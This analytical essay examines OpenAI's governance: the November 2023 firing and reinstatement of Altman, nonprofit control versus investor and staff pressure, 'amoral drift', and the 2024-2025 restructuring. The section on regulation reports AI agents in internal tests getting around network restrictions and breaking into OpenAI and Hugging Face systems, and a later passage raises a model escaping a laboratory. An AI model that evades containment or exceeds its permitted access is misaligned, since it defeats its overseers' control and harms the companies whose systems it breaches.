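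Altman had discussed the new directors with Microsoft's executives by text message that day. Unredacted messages released at the trial and described by GeekWire show that Microsoft opposed Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google's cloud business. Nadella also ruled out Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. He testified that he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, considered Summers too risky, and Altman asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella told the court that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them, GeekWire reported. He was formally right, but in practice Altman, whom the board had just fired, was clearing his future supervisors with OpenAI's largest investor.

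### Competing accounts of the cause

The directors argued that they could no longer believe Altman. McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about him, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. When she joined in 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, which she believed could resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, because outside directors learn about a company mostly from its chief executive.

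She and Toner had learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release. The New Yorker reported a more serious omission. In many hours of briefings, Altman did not mention that Microsoft had let people in India use an early ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review. McCauley heard about it from an employee as she was leaving a meeting.

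Sutskever made the fullest case against Altman. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his testimony that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. The resulting 52-page memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. According to Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors because he thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

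Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. She stood by the substance at the trial, where she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But Sutskever admitted under questioning that he had not checked her stories with the other people involved. One story concerned whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had gone through OpenAI's internal safety review. At the time, he believed he knew what had happened, but he later realized that his knowledge was only second-hand.

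Altman insisted under cross-examination at the trial that the cause was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, not lying (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). There was already a quarrel over board seats. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that Sutskever remembered as critical of OpenAI and complimentary about Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to inappropriate for a director, and told Altman he would support asking her to leave. At least one of the four had therefore recently considered removing another, which makes it harder to believe that the board worked calmly through the evidence.

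The law firm WilmerHale, which carried out the promised review, interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors and customers. The firm found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith.

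OpenAI never published a full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in a settlement whose terms Altman had to accept. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but some directors told The New Yorker that questions about the review might call for another one. The summary's findings about the board's haste are easy to accept because they match Sutskever's description of a rushed process and an inexperienced board. Its judgment that Altman's conduct did not require his removal is harder to assess without the evidence.

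The finding about product safety means only that no dangerous product prompted the vote. A board that cannot rely on its chief executive's account of safety reviews still has a safety problem, because it would not know about a dangerous product if there were one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, similarly testified that a board could not accept a false claim that a model needed no safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming that Altman had made such a claim about GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever had never verified that he had.

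### Legal and practical control

Legal control is the right to make a decision that courts will uphold. Practical control is the ability to keep that decision in force when the people it affects can withdraw their work, money or equipment. OpenAI's board had nearly complete legal control over who ran the company. The three holdouts were still a majority of the board, and nobody could have forced them to accept the settlement that week, but they agreed to it, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

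The directors gave way because almost everything that made OpenAI valuable could move to Microsoft. The staff had the expertise, and Microsoft had the computers, the money to hire everyone and a license to OpenAI's existing technology. Nadella testified that even if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft's position would not "just disappear" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

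An ordinary company's board would also struggle if 97% of its staff threatened to leave. But the company's largest stockholders, who would normally have elected the board, might support it, calm the staff or put in more money. No investor had elected OpenAI's directors, so they had no powerful ally.

The board's legal control also had a gap. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, changes to OpenAI's structure, mergers and dissolution needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, discovered the clause on mergers as the deal was closing. He thought it betrayed most of the Charter, because Microsoft could now stop OpenAI from joining forces with a careful rival that was close to AGI. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not remember his argument with Amodei about the clause.

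The clause could have mattered in November 2023. On the Saturday after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Toner publicly disputed this and denied having arranged the call with Anthropic. Both companies dropped the idea almost immediately because of practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify. Microsoft could probably have blocked the merger anyway.

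During a meeting that week, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. The employees quoted her remark in their letter as proof that the board was unfit. The remark was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's purpose, since OpenAI existed to make AGI benefit humanity and its own survival was only a means to that. The directors of an ordinary company could hardly have said the same about destroying theirs. But destroying OpenAI would have served the mission only if its people and technology had scattered, and Microsoft was offering to reassemble them inside an ordinary company, where no charity could restrain them.

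To make the dismissal last, the board would have needed several things it did not have:

- Evidence it could publish on Friday afternoon. A few documented, first-hand examples of Altman misleading the directors would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to him. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation.
- A successor with the support of the other executives. Murati had less than a day's notice and lasted one weekend. By Monday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, the employees' letter claimed that the remaining executives had recommended that the board resign.
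- An answer about the share sale. Thrive's commitment to go ahead under a new chief executive would have removed one reason to want the old one back.
- Some hold over Microsoft, such as a second supplier of computing or a contract (if the law allowed one) that kept it from hiring the staff en masse.
- Enough money and patience to survive the departure of many good researchers.

Most of these would have required the directors to confide in other people weeks in advance, and they kept quiet because they feared what Altman would do if he heard. Secrecy allowed them to complete the vote, but it also meant that nobody was ready to defend them on Friday afternoon.

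### Failed structure, poor execution or a fair revolt

People who think nonprofit control failed can point out that the first time the board used its power over the chief executive, it lost within five days. The pressures that defeated it had also been building for years. Murati's notes from 2022 record that the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had told them they had to reach to secure Microsoft's next investment. By 2023 the staff had joined, and held equity in, a fast-growing technology company, although a charity controlled it.

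There is also a strong case that the board failed through poor execution. WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect to destabilize the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Directors who misjudge their own staff that badly may fail where others would have succeeded. Better preparation might have split the employees instead of uniting them, particularly if the board had acted over a documented danger. But even a well-prepared board would have faced Microsoft's job offers and employees waiting to sell their shares. Poor execution made the defeat so quick, but the company's structure left the directors very little room for mistakes.

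The most sympathetic view of the revolt is that it corrected a mistake. Four people who answered to no electorate had made a drastic decision without explaining it. The employees knew the company better than the outside directors did, and nearly all of them objected. If the directors were wrong, the employees' threat to resign was the only quick remedy, since an attorney general would have taken months to act.

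The 747 signatures are weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than they appear. The signatories had not seen Sutskever's memo, and many stood to gain from the share sale. According to a news report that Sarkari Forms reposted, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court she signed because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. A staff revolt can stop a foolish board, but it can just as easily stop a sensible one whose decision would cost the staff money. A board that puts safety first will sometimes have to make such decisions.

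### The board by the end of 2024

When OpenAI announced the results of the review in March 2024, it also put Altman back on the board and added three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in November; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and set up a board committee on its mission and strategy.

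Altman was therefore back on the board that could dismiss him. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then replied, "I have no present intent of doing so."

By July 2024 Microsoft had given up its observer position on OpenAI's board, and Apple was not going to take one, as Meyer (2024) reported in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*.

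Campbell testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked the old board's experience with safety. When asked why none of the directors he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity" to make sure that OpenAI did not blow up. OpenAI partly filled this gap in safety experience in 2024 by appointing Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who later chaired the board's safety committee. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, also joined that year. Of the nine directors at the end of 2024, only D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman, and only Altman worked for the company.

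## 2023 to 2025: the argument over whether a company's structure can restrain it

Two weeks after Altman agreed to return to OpenAI, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School published a Harvard Business Review article about the upheaval. He concluded that corporate governance, the rules about who runs a company and for whose benefit, is a poor defense against catastrophic AI. Matteo Gatti summarized the article in 2024 on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. Whether Tallarita was right depends on what an ordinary company would get wrong and whether a company with an unusual structure could resist the pressure to make the same mistakes.

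### What an ordinary company would get wrong

Stockholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a corporation cannot pay for all the harm it has done, its victims normally cannot collect the rest from its owners. Few companies can do more damage than they are worth, so this rarely matters much, but a company building superintelligence might do that much damage.

Take an invented company worth $1 trillion, which is about what Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, gives as the value of Anthropic after its stock market listing. The company can release a model that will earn its owners $100 billion. There is a 2% chance that the model will do $20 trillion of harm, in which case the company pays its victims everything it is worth and closes. The expected results are:

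- for the owners, $100 billion − 2% × $1 trillion = a gain of $80 billion
- for society, owners included, $100 billion − 2% × $20 trillion = a loss of $300 billion

The owners gain from the release if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society loses if it is above 0.5%. Between those figures, a board that serves its stockholders faithfully will release a model that society would be better off without.

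The example leaves out customers' gains from the model, which would make the release worth the risk if they came to more than $300 billion. It also leaves out that directors fear prison and disgrace, and would have to live through the disaster themselves. No real board has a figure as firm as 2%. If the testers' estimates ran from 0.1% to 5%, people who stood to gain from the release would find reasons to believe the low ones.

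Public benefit corporations and companies under nonprofit control limit their owners' losses in the same way, but these structures can change who makes the decision. Trustees who own no shares get none of the $80 billion, so they have no financial reason to ignore the $20 trillion, but employees with shares do. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that workers on a plain salary tend to prefer a stable employer, while workers paid partly in equity have a large possible gain to weigh against the risk of bankruptcy. Venture capitalists also have reason to encourage risky strategies, because they count on one or two huge successes to pay for many failures.

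Another argument for special structures is that a company with superintelligence might escape outside control. Corporate law relies on regulators, courts and voters to protect the public, which works only while they are stronger than the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution* (2025) warns that corporations equipped with AI could gain unchecked influence over public debate and elections. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues add in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that governments depend on some of the companies they regulate, and that independent evaluators can warn a laboratory but cannot stop it.

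If outsiders cannot stop the company, the restraint has to come from inside, but a company strong enough to ignore a government could presumably ignore its own trustees. Tallarita also asked what happens if the AI itself becomes uncontrollable. Corporate governance deals with unforeseen events by giving somebody final authority over the company's assets, and that authority is useless over a machine the company cannot turn off. Any internal check would therefore have to work early, while the overseers could still control the company and the company could still control the AI.

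The third argument is about competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that paused could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world might be no safer. This supports binding every company at once more than it supports changing the structure of one, since a nonprofit's directors face the same rivals. A special structure makes it easier for a board to accept falling behind, but that helps only if rivals also slow down or if the company's own model was the main danger.

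Supporters of these structures think a company can raise money from investors and still resist their demands. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's legal advisers say the goal is a legal structure that would commit the company to safety while letting investors earn profits. They aim to guard against investors' demands, though not everyone agrees that investors want only money.

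### What stockholders want

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should pursue only profit. On this view, stockholders who care about a cause can give their dividends to it, and governments can deal with the harm companies do. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that this fails when a company cannot easily separate the harm from how it makes money. For example, burning less coal is cheaper than cleaning the air afterwards, so a stockholder who cares about clean air is better off if the company pollutes less than if it pays a bigger dividend for the stockholder to spend on cleanup. Governments also cannot regulate every harm perfectly.

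Hart and Zingales conclude that managers should aim for shareholder welfare rather than the highest share price. Shareholder welfare covers everything shareholders care about as people, and they suggest letting shareholders vote on company policy as one way to find out what that includes.

An AI disaster fits their argument well, since no dividend could repair $20 trillion of harm. But a shareholder vote would not necessarily stop the invented company's release. Suppose the shareholders are selfish but hold other investments that the disaster would damage. Their expected gain from the release is $80 billion, which a 2% chance of losing $4 trillion would cancel. They would vote no only if they expected to bear more than that $4 trillion of the harm, on top of losing the company. That is a fifth of the total harm. The shareholders of one company, even a very large one, are unlikely to own a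 fifth of everything a global disaster would destroy, so a vote against the release would have to come mostly from concern for other people.

Some stockholders do vote that way. Hart and Zingales (2022) describe a dramatic increase in stockholder pressure on environmental and social issues, sometimes for changes that might lower a company's market value. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter, there has since been a significant backlash, and many companies have retreated from such commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both private from 2023 to 2025, and the investors voting would mostly have been venture funds, large technology companies and staff, rather than the broad public that Hart and Zingales have in mind.

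Even stockholders with a conscience may not protect a company's principles. Hart and Zingales show why with the example of a takeover, illustrated here with invented numbers. A careful company has a million shares worth $100 each. A bidder who plans to cut its safety work offers $110 per share. The cuts would do $50 million of harm to outsiders, or $50 per share. If the stockholders decided together, and cared about outsiders even a quarter as much as about themselves, they would refuse, because they would count the harm as $12.50 per share, more than the $10 they would gain. But a stockholder with 100 shares gains $1,000 by selling, and her shares will almost certainly not decide whether the bid succeeds. She does not feel responsible for the result, so she sells, and the other stockholders do the same.

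A board that expects a takeover bid may cut the safety work itself, to raise the share price and leave a bidder no gain to offer shareholders. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They add that drift can happen even when nobody is bidding, because directors generally believe they have a duty to maximize the value of the shares. A founder who wants to prevent it can write principles into the charter, give some shares extra votes or install a board like a charity's. All of these take power away from ordinary stockholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

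### The drift argument

The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that the two companies protected themselves against the wrong people. Their stockholders had little power, but their employees and their suppliers of computing had a great deal, and the companies had given them equity. Put together with Tallarita's points about capital, and with the effect of competition for customers, the argument runs like this:

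1. A leading AI developer needs more capital than donors will give, and investors prefer companies that promise them more profit.
2. It cannot afford to pay researchers and suppliers entirely in cash, so it pays them partly in equity, and they too come to want profit.
3. Customers buy the best product available. A company that holds its product back loses revenue, which makes it harder to raise capital and keep staff.
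4. Any board, trust or foundation with the power to turn down profit therefore depends on people who would lose money if it did, and who can take their work or funds elsewhere.
5. When the overseers resist, they either give way or lose their seats to people who are less likely to resist.

OpenAI's early history supports the claim about capital, since its donors gave a small fraction of what it thought it needed. Tallarita argues more generally that even if lawyers could write a contract that completely prevented a company from putting profit first, the company would attract less money than rivals with vaguer commitments, because investors want profits.

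Anthropic's listing in November 2026 poses a problem for this view. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion in a private placement, although trustees with no financial stake elect most of its directors. Investors may accept real restraint if the business is good enough, or they may expect the trustees never to cost them much, which would fit the drift argument. We would learn which only if the trustees blocked something very profitable and Anthropic then tried to raise money again.

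The chapter's main contribution is its second step, about staff and suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders": people who want profit as stockholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. A research team that resigns can end a project, whereas a venture fund does little damage by selling its shares. In February 2024, the price at which OpenAI's employees could sell their shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the dismissal in November 2023, some investors considered writing the equity down to zero. AI researchers had little reason to share the usual fear of layoffs, which might make staff cautious, because other companies were so eager to hire them.

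Holding equity does not determine what employees want, though. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's safety methods, stayed but said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If enough valuable researchers felt as they do, the staff's power to leave could protect a safety board under pressure instead of defeating it. The drift argument relies on the assumption that financial motives outweigh safety concerns on average, which is plausible, but the balance will differ between companies and may depend on whom they hire.

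A company could also change how it pays its employees. The chapter considers shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Such shares also usually pay out after about three years, while the harm from today's research might appear much later. Another option is to borrow from people who care about the mission and use the cash for salaries. Scholars have proposed bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest debt that turns into shares, diluting everyone else's holdings, if the founders abandon the mission. Both would make drifting from the mission expensive for the people pushing for it. But a company that needs tens of billions of dollars would have trouble finding enough lenders willing to accept these terms.

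Product markets push companies toward safety when failures are frequent and visible. A bank, for example, will not keep paying for an AI agent that leaks its customers' records. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects that good practices at the leading companies would become a benchmark for the rest, so a careful leader might make its rivals more careful too. But customers cannot see a 2% chance of disaster, and most of the harm would fall on other people. The market therefore barely rewards a company for waiting because of such a risk, which is the kind that special structures are meant to address.

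The main evidence for the claim that overseers lose when they resist is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board gave way to its staff and Microsoft. Tallarita observed that by hiring Altman and his colleagues, Microsoft would in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Any company with tight rules has this weakness, because its employees can take their knowledge to a company with looser rules.

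One case cannot establish a rule, especially when the board had prepared so badly. The chapter's account of what happened is also admittedly speculative. The chapter cites research, mostly from Europe, in which companies owned by foundations did fairly well, and in which some distance between foundation directors and managers helped keep the managers from becoming driven by profit. Overseers can also have influence without winning a public fight, if executives drop risky plans because they expect a refusal.

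They can also fail without one. The chapter's best example is the question of who polices Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's legal advisers, Anthropic and groups of its larger, longer-term stockholders can sue the trustees. Stockholders might well sue trustees who damaged the business, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allowed something dangerous and profitable. This could give trustees who want to avoid lawsuits an incentive to put the business ahead of safety.

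Charity law at least gives enforcement to someone outside the company. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) examines OpenAI as a charity that controls businesses. The law requires such an organization to put its charitable purpose first, so drift is a legal problem. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the same scholars, warns that if OpenAI failed to meet the requirements of its charitable status, its businesses would put their own profits ahead of that purpose. It concludes that some government authority must stay alert. An attorney general does not need OpenAI's investors, cannot lose staff to Microsoft and has no product to sell, so the first four steps do not apply to that office. Politics and a shortage of time may still weaken it.

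Gatti's review adds a reason why drift might happen even without a hostile investor or a staff revolt. Boards with wide discretion serve investors reasonably well because managers' pay, their careers and the threat of a takeover all encourage managers to do so. Managers have no comparable incentives to pursue safety, so a board told to use its discretion for humanity depends heavily on the character of its members. The alternative is to write specific duties into the company's rules, but management and investors pay the lawyers who write them, and nobody involved in the drafting represents the public.

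The steps add up to a strong and lasting pressure toward profit. They do not establish that every overseer will fail, and they give no date by which failure should have occurred, so the argument's supporters can always say that a surviving board has not yet faced a real test. Tallarita still sees some value in structure. He wants AI companies to appoint directors with more varied outlooks and to expect more of their time, and he thinks combining the profit motive with safety is more promising than trying to suppress it. For catastrophic risks, he looks to the government and to "extraordinary legal controls" like those for nuclear proliferation.

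### An ordinary company under strong law

If restraint has to come mostly from the law anyway, an ordinary company might be good enough. Ordinary companies fly airliners, run nuclear power stations and make vaccines, and few people say their directors should owe a duty to humanity. Safety authorities license what these companies do, and courts make them pay for accidents. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, points to society's long experience with companies that develop dangerous technologies, and argues that outside regulation remains essential for weighing the benefits of corporate AI against its risks (Strine, 2025).

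Law also solves the problem of competition better than any charter can. If a statute requires every developer to finish certain tests before a release, careful developers don't fall behind competitors that would otherwise skip the tests. The statute also applies whatever a developer's legal form. Ball would regulate AI companies rather than individual models, because developers now change their models almost weekly, while the companies are more stable.

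Liability alone would not stop the invented company's release, because the owners expect to gain $80 billion even after allowing for the chance that victims take everything the company has. Compulsory insurance would stop it, because the fair premium for a 2% chance of $20 trillion in damage is $400 billion, four times what the release would earn. No private insurer could pay out $20 trillion, so a government would have to back the policy. A regulator could instead forbid releases with a risk above 0.5%, if anyone could measure the risk that precisely.

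The most obvious reply is that such law has to exist. Ball wrote in 2025 that the United States and much of the world had very few rules made for AI, and he doubted that a traditional regulator would adapt quickly enough. Governments can regulate only within their borders. Strine also worries about corporations undermining regulation, and an AI company might be unusually good at that. An ordinary company that profits from weak rules has a strong reason to lobby for them, and its directors can defend the lobbying as good business.

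Gadinis (2026) argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* that corporate law already governs AI while legislators deliberate. He points to Musk's case against Altman, in which two founders used the law of charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control to fight over how to build the technology. But an ordinary company has no charitable purpose for a court to enforce, so part of this legal restraint exists only because OpenAI began as a nonprofit.

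Regulators also find out about problems late. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. A regulator waiting for a company to apply to release a product would have known even less. Somebody inside the company has to look for such problems and have the power to stop the work.

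That somebody could be a legally protected safety officer in an otherwise ordinary company, so the reply does not prove that the whole structure must be unusual. It does mean that regulation will rely on decisions made inside laboratories by people whose bosses may prefer not to know. A special structure is useful if it protects those people, but harmful if legislators take it as a reason not to regulate the industry.

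### Directors who answer to no one

Critics of special structures also think investors supervise companies better than the drift argument implies. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic take money from people who want profit and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. They have found only one earlier company where such guardians could overrule investors, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. They argue that the guardians there hurt the investors and also set back their own mission.

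They worry that even well-meaning directors who answer to nobody can be wrong for years, or confuse the mission with their own politics, and that no one can replace them. Investors are at least numerous and attentive, and they lose money when a company is badly run. Will's objection that boards serving everyone end up accountable to no one also applies here.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end its trust, as Fortune (2026) reported. People who fear drift will dislike the arrangement for the same reason, since investors are most likely to agree on ending the trust when it is about to cost them a lot of money. No wording of the clause will please both sides, because investors who can override foolish trustees can also override wise ones.

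Accountability to investors protects against waste and incompetence, but it makes matters worse in the invented company, because investors who understood the numbers would replace a board that refused the release. If the aim is to stop harm to outsiders, directors need to answer to someone who cares about outsiders. The charity-law scholars want a watchful public authority to play roughly that role.

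The two main criticisms of these structures weaken each other. A board of guardians that staff and investors can easily wear down can't do much damage to the business, and if the guardians can defy investors for years, drift is not inevitable. A badly designed board can still both harm the business and give in to pressure. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on a Friday in November 2023, they put their employees' share sale in doubt, but by Tuesday night three of the four who had dismissed him had agreed to leave the board.

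### If AI's effects arrive slowly

The argument that a company developing superintelligence can't be an ordinary company assumes that one company's decision could change the world before anyone else can respond. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned this assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they objected to treating AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

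Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly and so will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense.

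If they are right, a laboratory's board is one safeguard among many. Hospitals, banks, courts and regulators would each decide what to do with a new model, and most mistakes would show up while there was still time to correct them. Nonprofit control and special trusts would add less safety than their supporters hope, and their drawbacks, such as making capital harder to raise and directors less accountable, would be harder to justify.

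But slow adoption does not protect people from harms that do not depend on customers using the technology. OpenAI's agents did not need hospitals or banks to adopt them before they could break into Hugging Face's systems. Clinical trials and procurement rules would not slow a model that escaped from a laboratory or that a company used secretly for its own ends. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could advance far inside one company. They doubt that this is close, because AI has improved much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for one of the group's tests.

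A company that waits to see whether AI's effects are fast or slow before changing its structure will have to ask its stockholders to give up control when that control is most valuable. DeepMind's failed negotiation with Google suggests that they are likely to refuse.

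## December 2024 to October 2025: OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, about a year after the board dismissed and reinstated Altman, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become a wealthy charity that owned some of the company's shares. In October 2025, after negotiations with Microsoft and two attorneys general, OpenAI completed a different deal. The nonprofit kept the power to choose the company's directors but gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps.

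### The proposal to end nonprofit control

OpenAI published its restructuring plan on December 27, 2024. The business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its existing interest for shares, at a value independent financial advisers would determine. It would then hire its own staff and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

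OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that AGI would take about $10 billion, but major companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI argued that investors were willing to back it on that scale but wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Not For Private Gain (2025), the campaign that organized the open letter to the attorneys general, quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said that some investors in its latest funding rounds had already written this into their contracts. If OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure, they could withhold some of the money they had promised or get their money back with interest. OpenAI also said that all its significant competitors could offer conventional equity to the researchers it wanted to hire.

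Competition makes this argument stronger than OpenAI's critics tended to admit. A profit cap keeps a fortune out of private hands only if the capped company is the one that earns it. By 2025, investors who disliked OpenAI's caps could buy shares in an uncapped rival. If enough of them did, OpenAI's nonprofit might end up controlling a laboratory that no longer mattered, with a right to profits above a cap that investors would never reach.

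Altman also connected the money to the mission. In his letter, which OpenAI published in May 2025, he recalled that many people around the company had once thought AI should be in the hands of a trusted few, but he now wanted everyone to have access to it. OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, so it limited their use and ran its systems slowly. He estimated that serving all of humanity would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions. For anyone who accepts his view of how AGI should benefit people, raising that money is part of the mission.

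These are good reasons to issue ordinary shares, but not to end nonprofit control. OpenAI said it objected to the old structure because the board could not directly consider investors' interests. Not For Private Gain replied that the board could already consider them whenever doing so helped the mission, and was only barred from favoring investors at the mission's expense.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded nonprofit doing good works elsewhere would leave the business too free to become a "normal company".

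### The opposition and the reversal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan leaked and more than two months before OpenAI published it. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could sue to stop a charity from giving away its assets, so the plan's opponents directed their arguments to the two attorneys general.

Not For Private Gain's April 2025 letter had signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and Hart and Zingales, the economists who had described amoral drift. The letter argued that under OpenAI's articles of incorporation, the company's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and building AGI is only one way to pursue that. A stronger competitive position therefore helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins. The signatories doubted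 this, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a broken promise to give 20% of OpenAI's computing power to the team responsible for making AGI safe. In their view, the best reason to prefer OpenAI to its rivals was the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which OpenAI was proposing to drop.

They also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They asked readers to imagine a charity for nuclear safety that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold it to a business to pay for other good causes. The comparison works only if the charity could really have influenced the bomb. OpenAI's nonprofit had used its control against the chief executive once, in November 2023, and lost within five days. The signatories seem to have understood this problem, because they also asked the attorneys general to make sure the board had the staff, information and independence to resist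 management.

A separate petition published by the San Francisco Foundation urged California to act because OpenAI, though a Delaware corporation, had built up its charitable assets in California and did most of its work there. OpenAI (2025) replied to the petition in a letter to Bonta on May 15. It said that it was obeying the law and that many of the legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

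By then OpenAI had already conceded the main point, announcing on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. Its critics were pleased but suspicious, and a week later Not For Private Gain (2025) sent the attorneys general a second letter explaining how little "control" might mean. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the business through a company it wholly owned, and the operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. A controlling stockholder of a corporation has much less power, because it can normally elect and remove directors but cannot manage the business.

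Those directors would also have the usual PBC duty to balance profit against the mission, no matter who elected them. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for putting revenue before safety, the replacement would have the same duty and face the same facts, and might feel bound to make the same choice. The letter therefore asked for a clause in the PBC's charter that would put the mission above every other interest.

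On September 11, 2025, OpenAI's chairman announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. Press reports in January had put it at about $30 billion. Taylor also promised that the PBC's charter would require the mission to guide safety decisions, which gave the critics part of what they had asked for.

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed their memorandum on October 27. Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes because of its talks with the two offices. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and judged the result much better than the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

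| | Before October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
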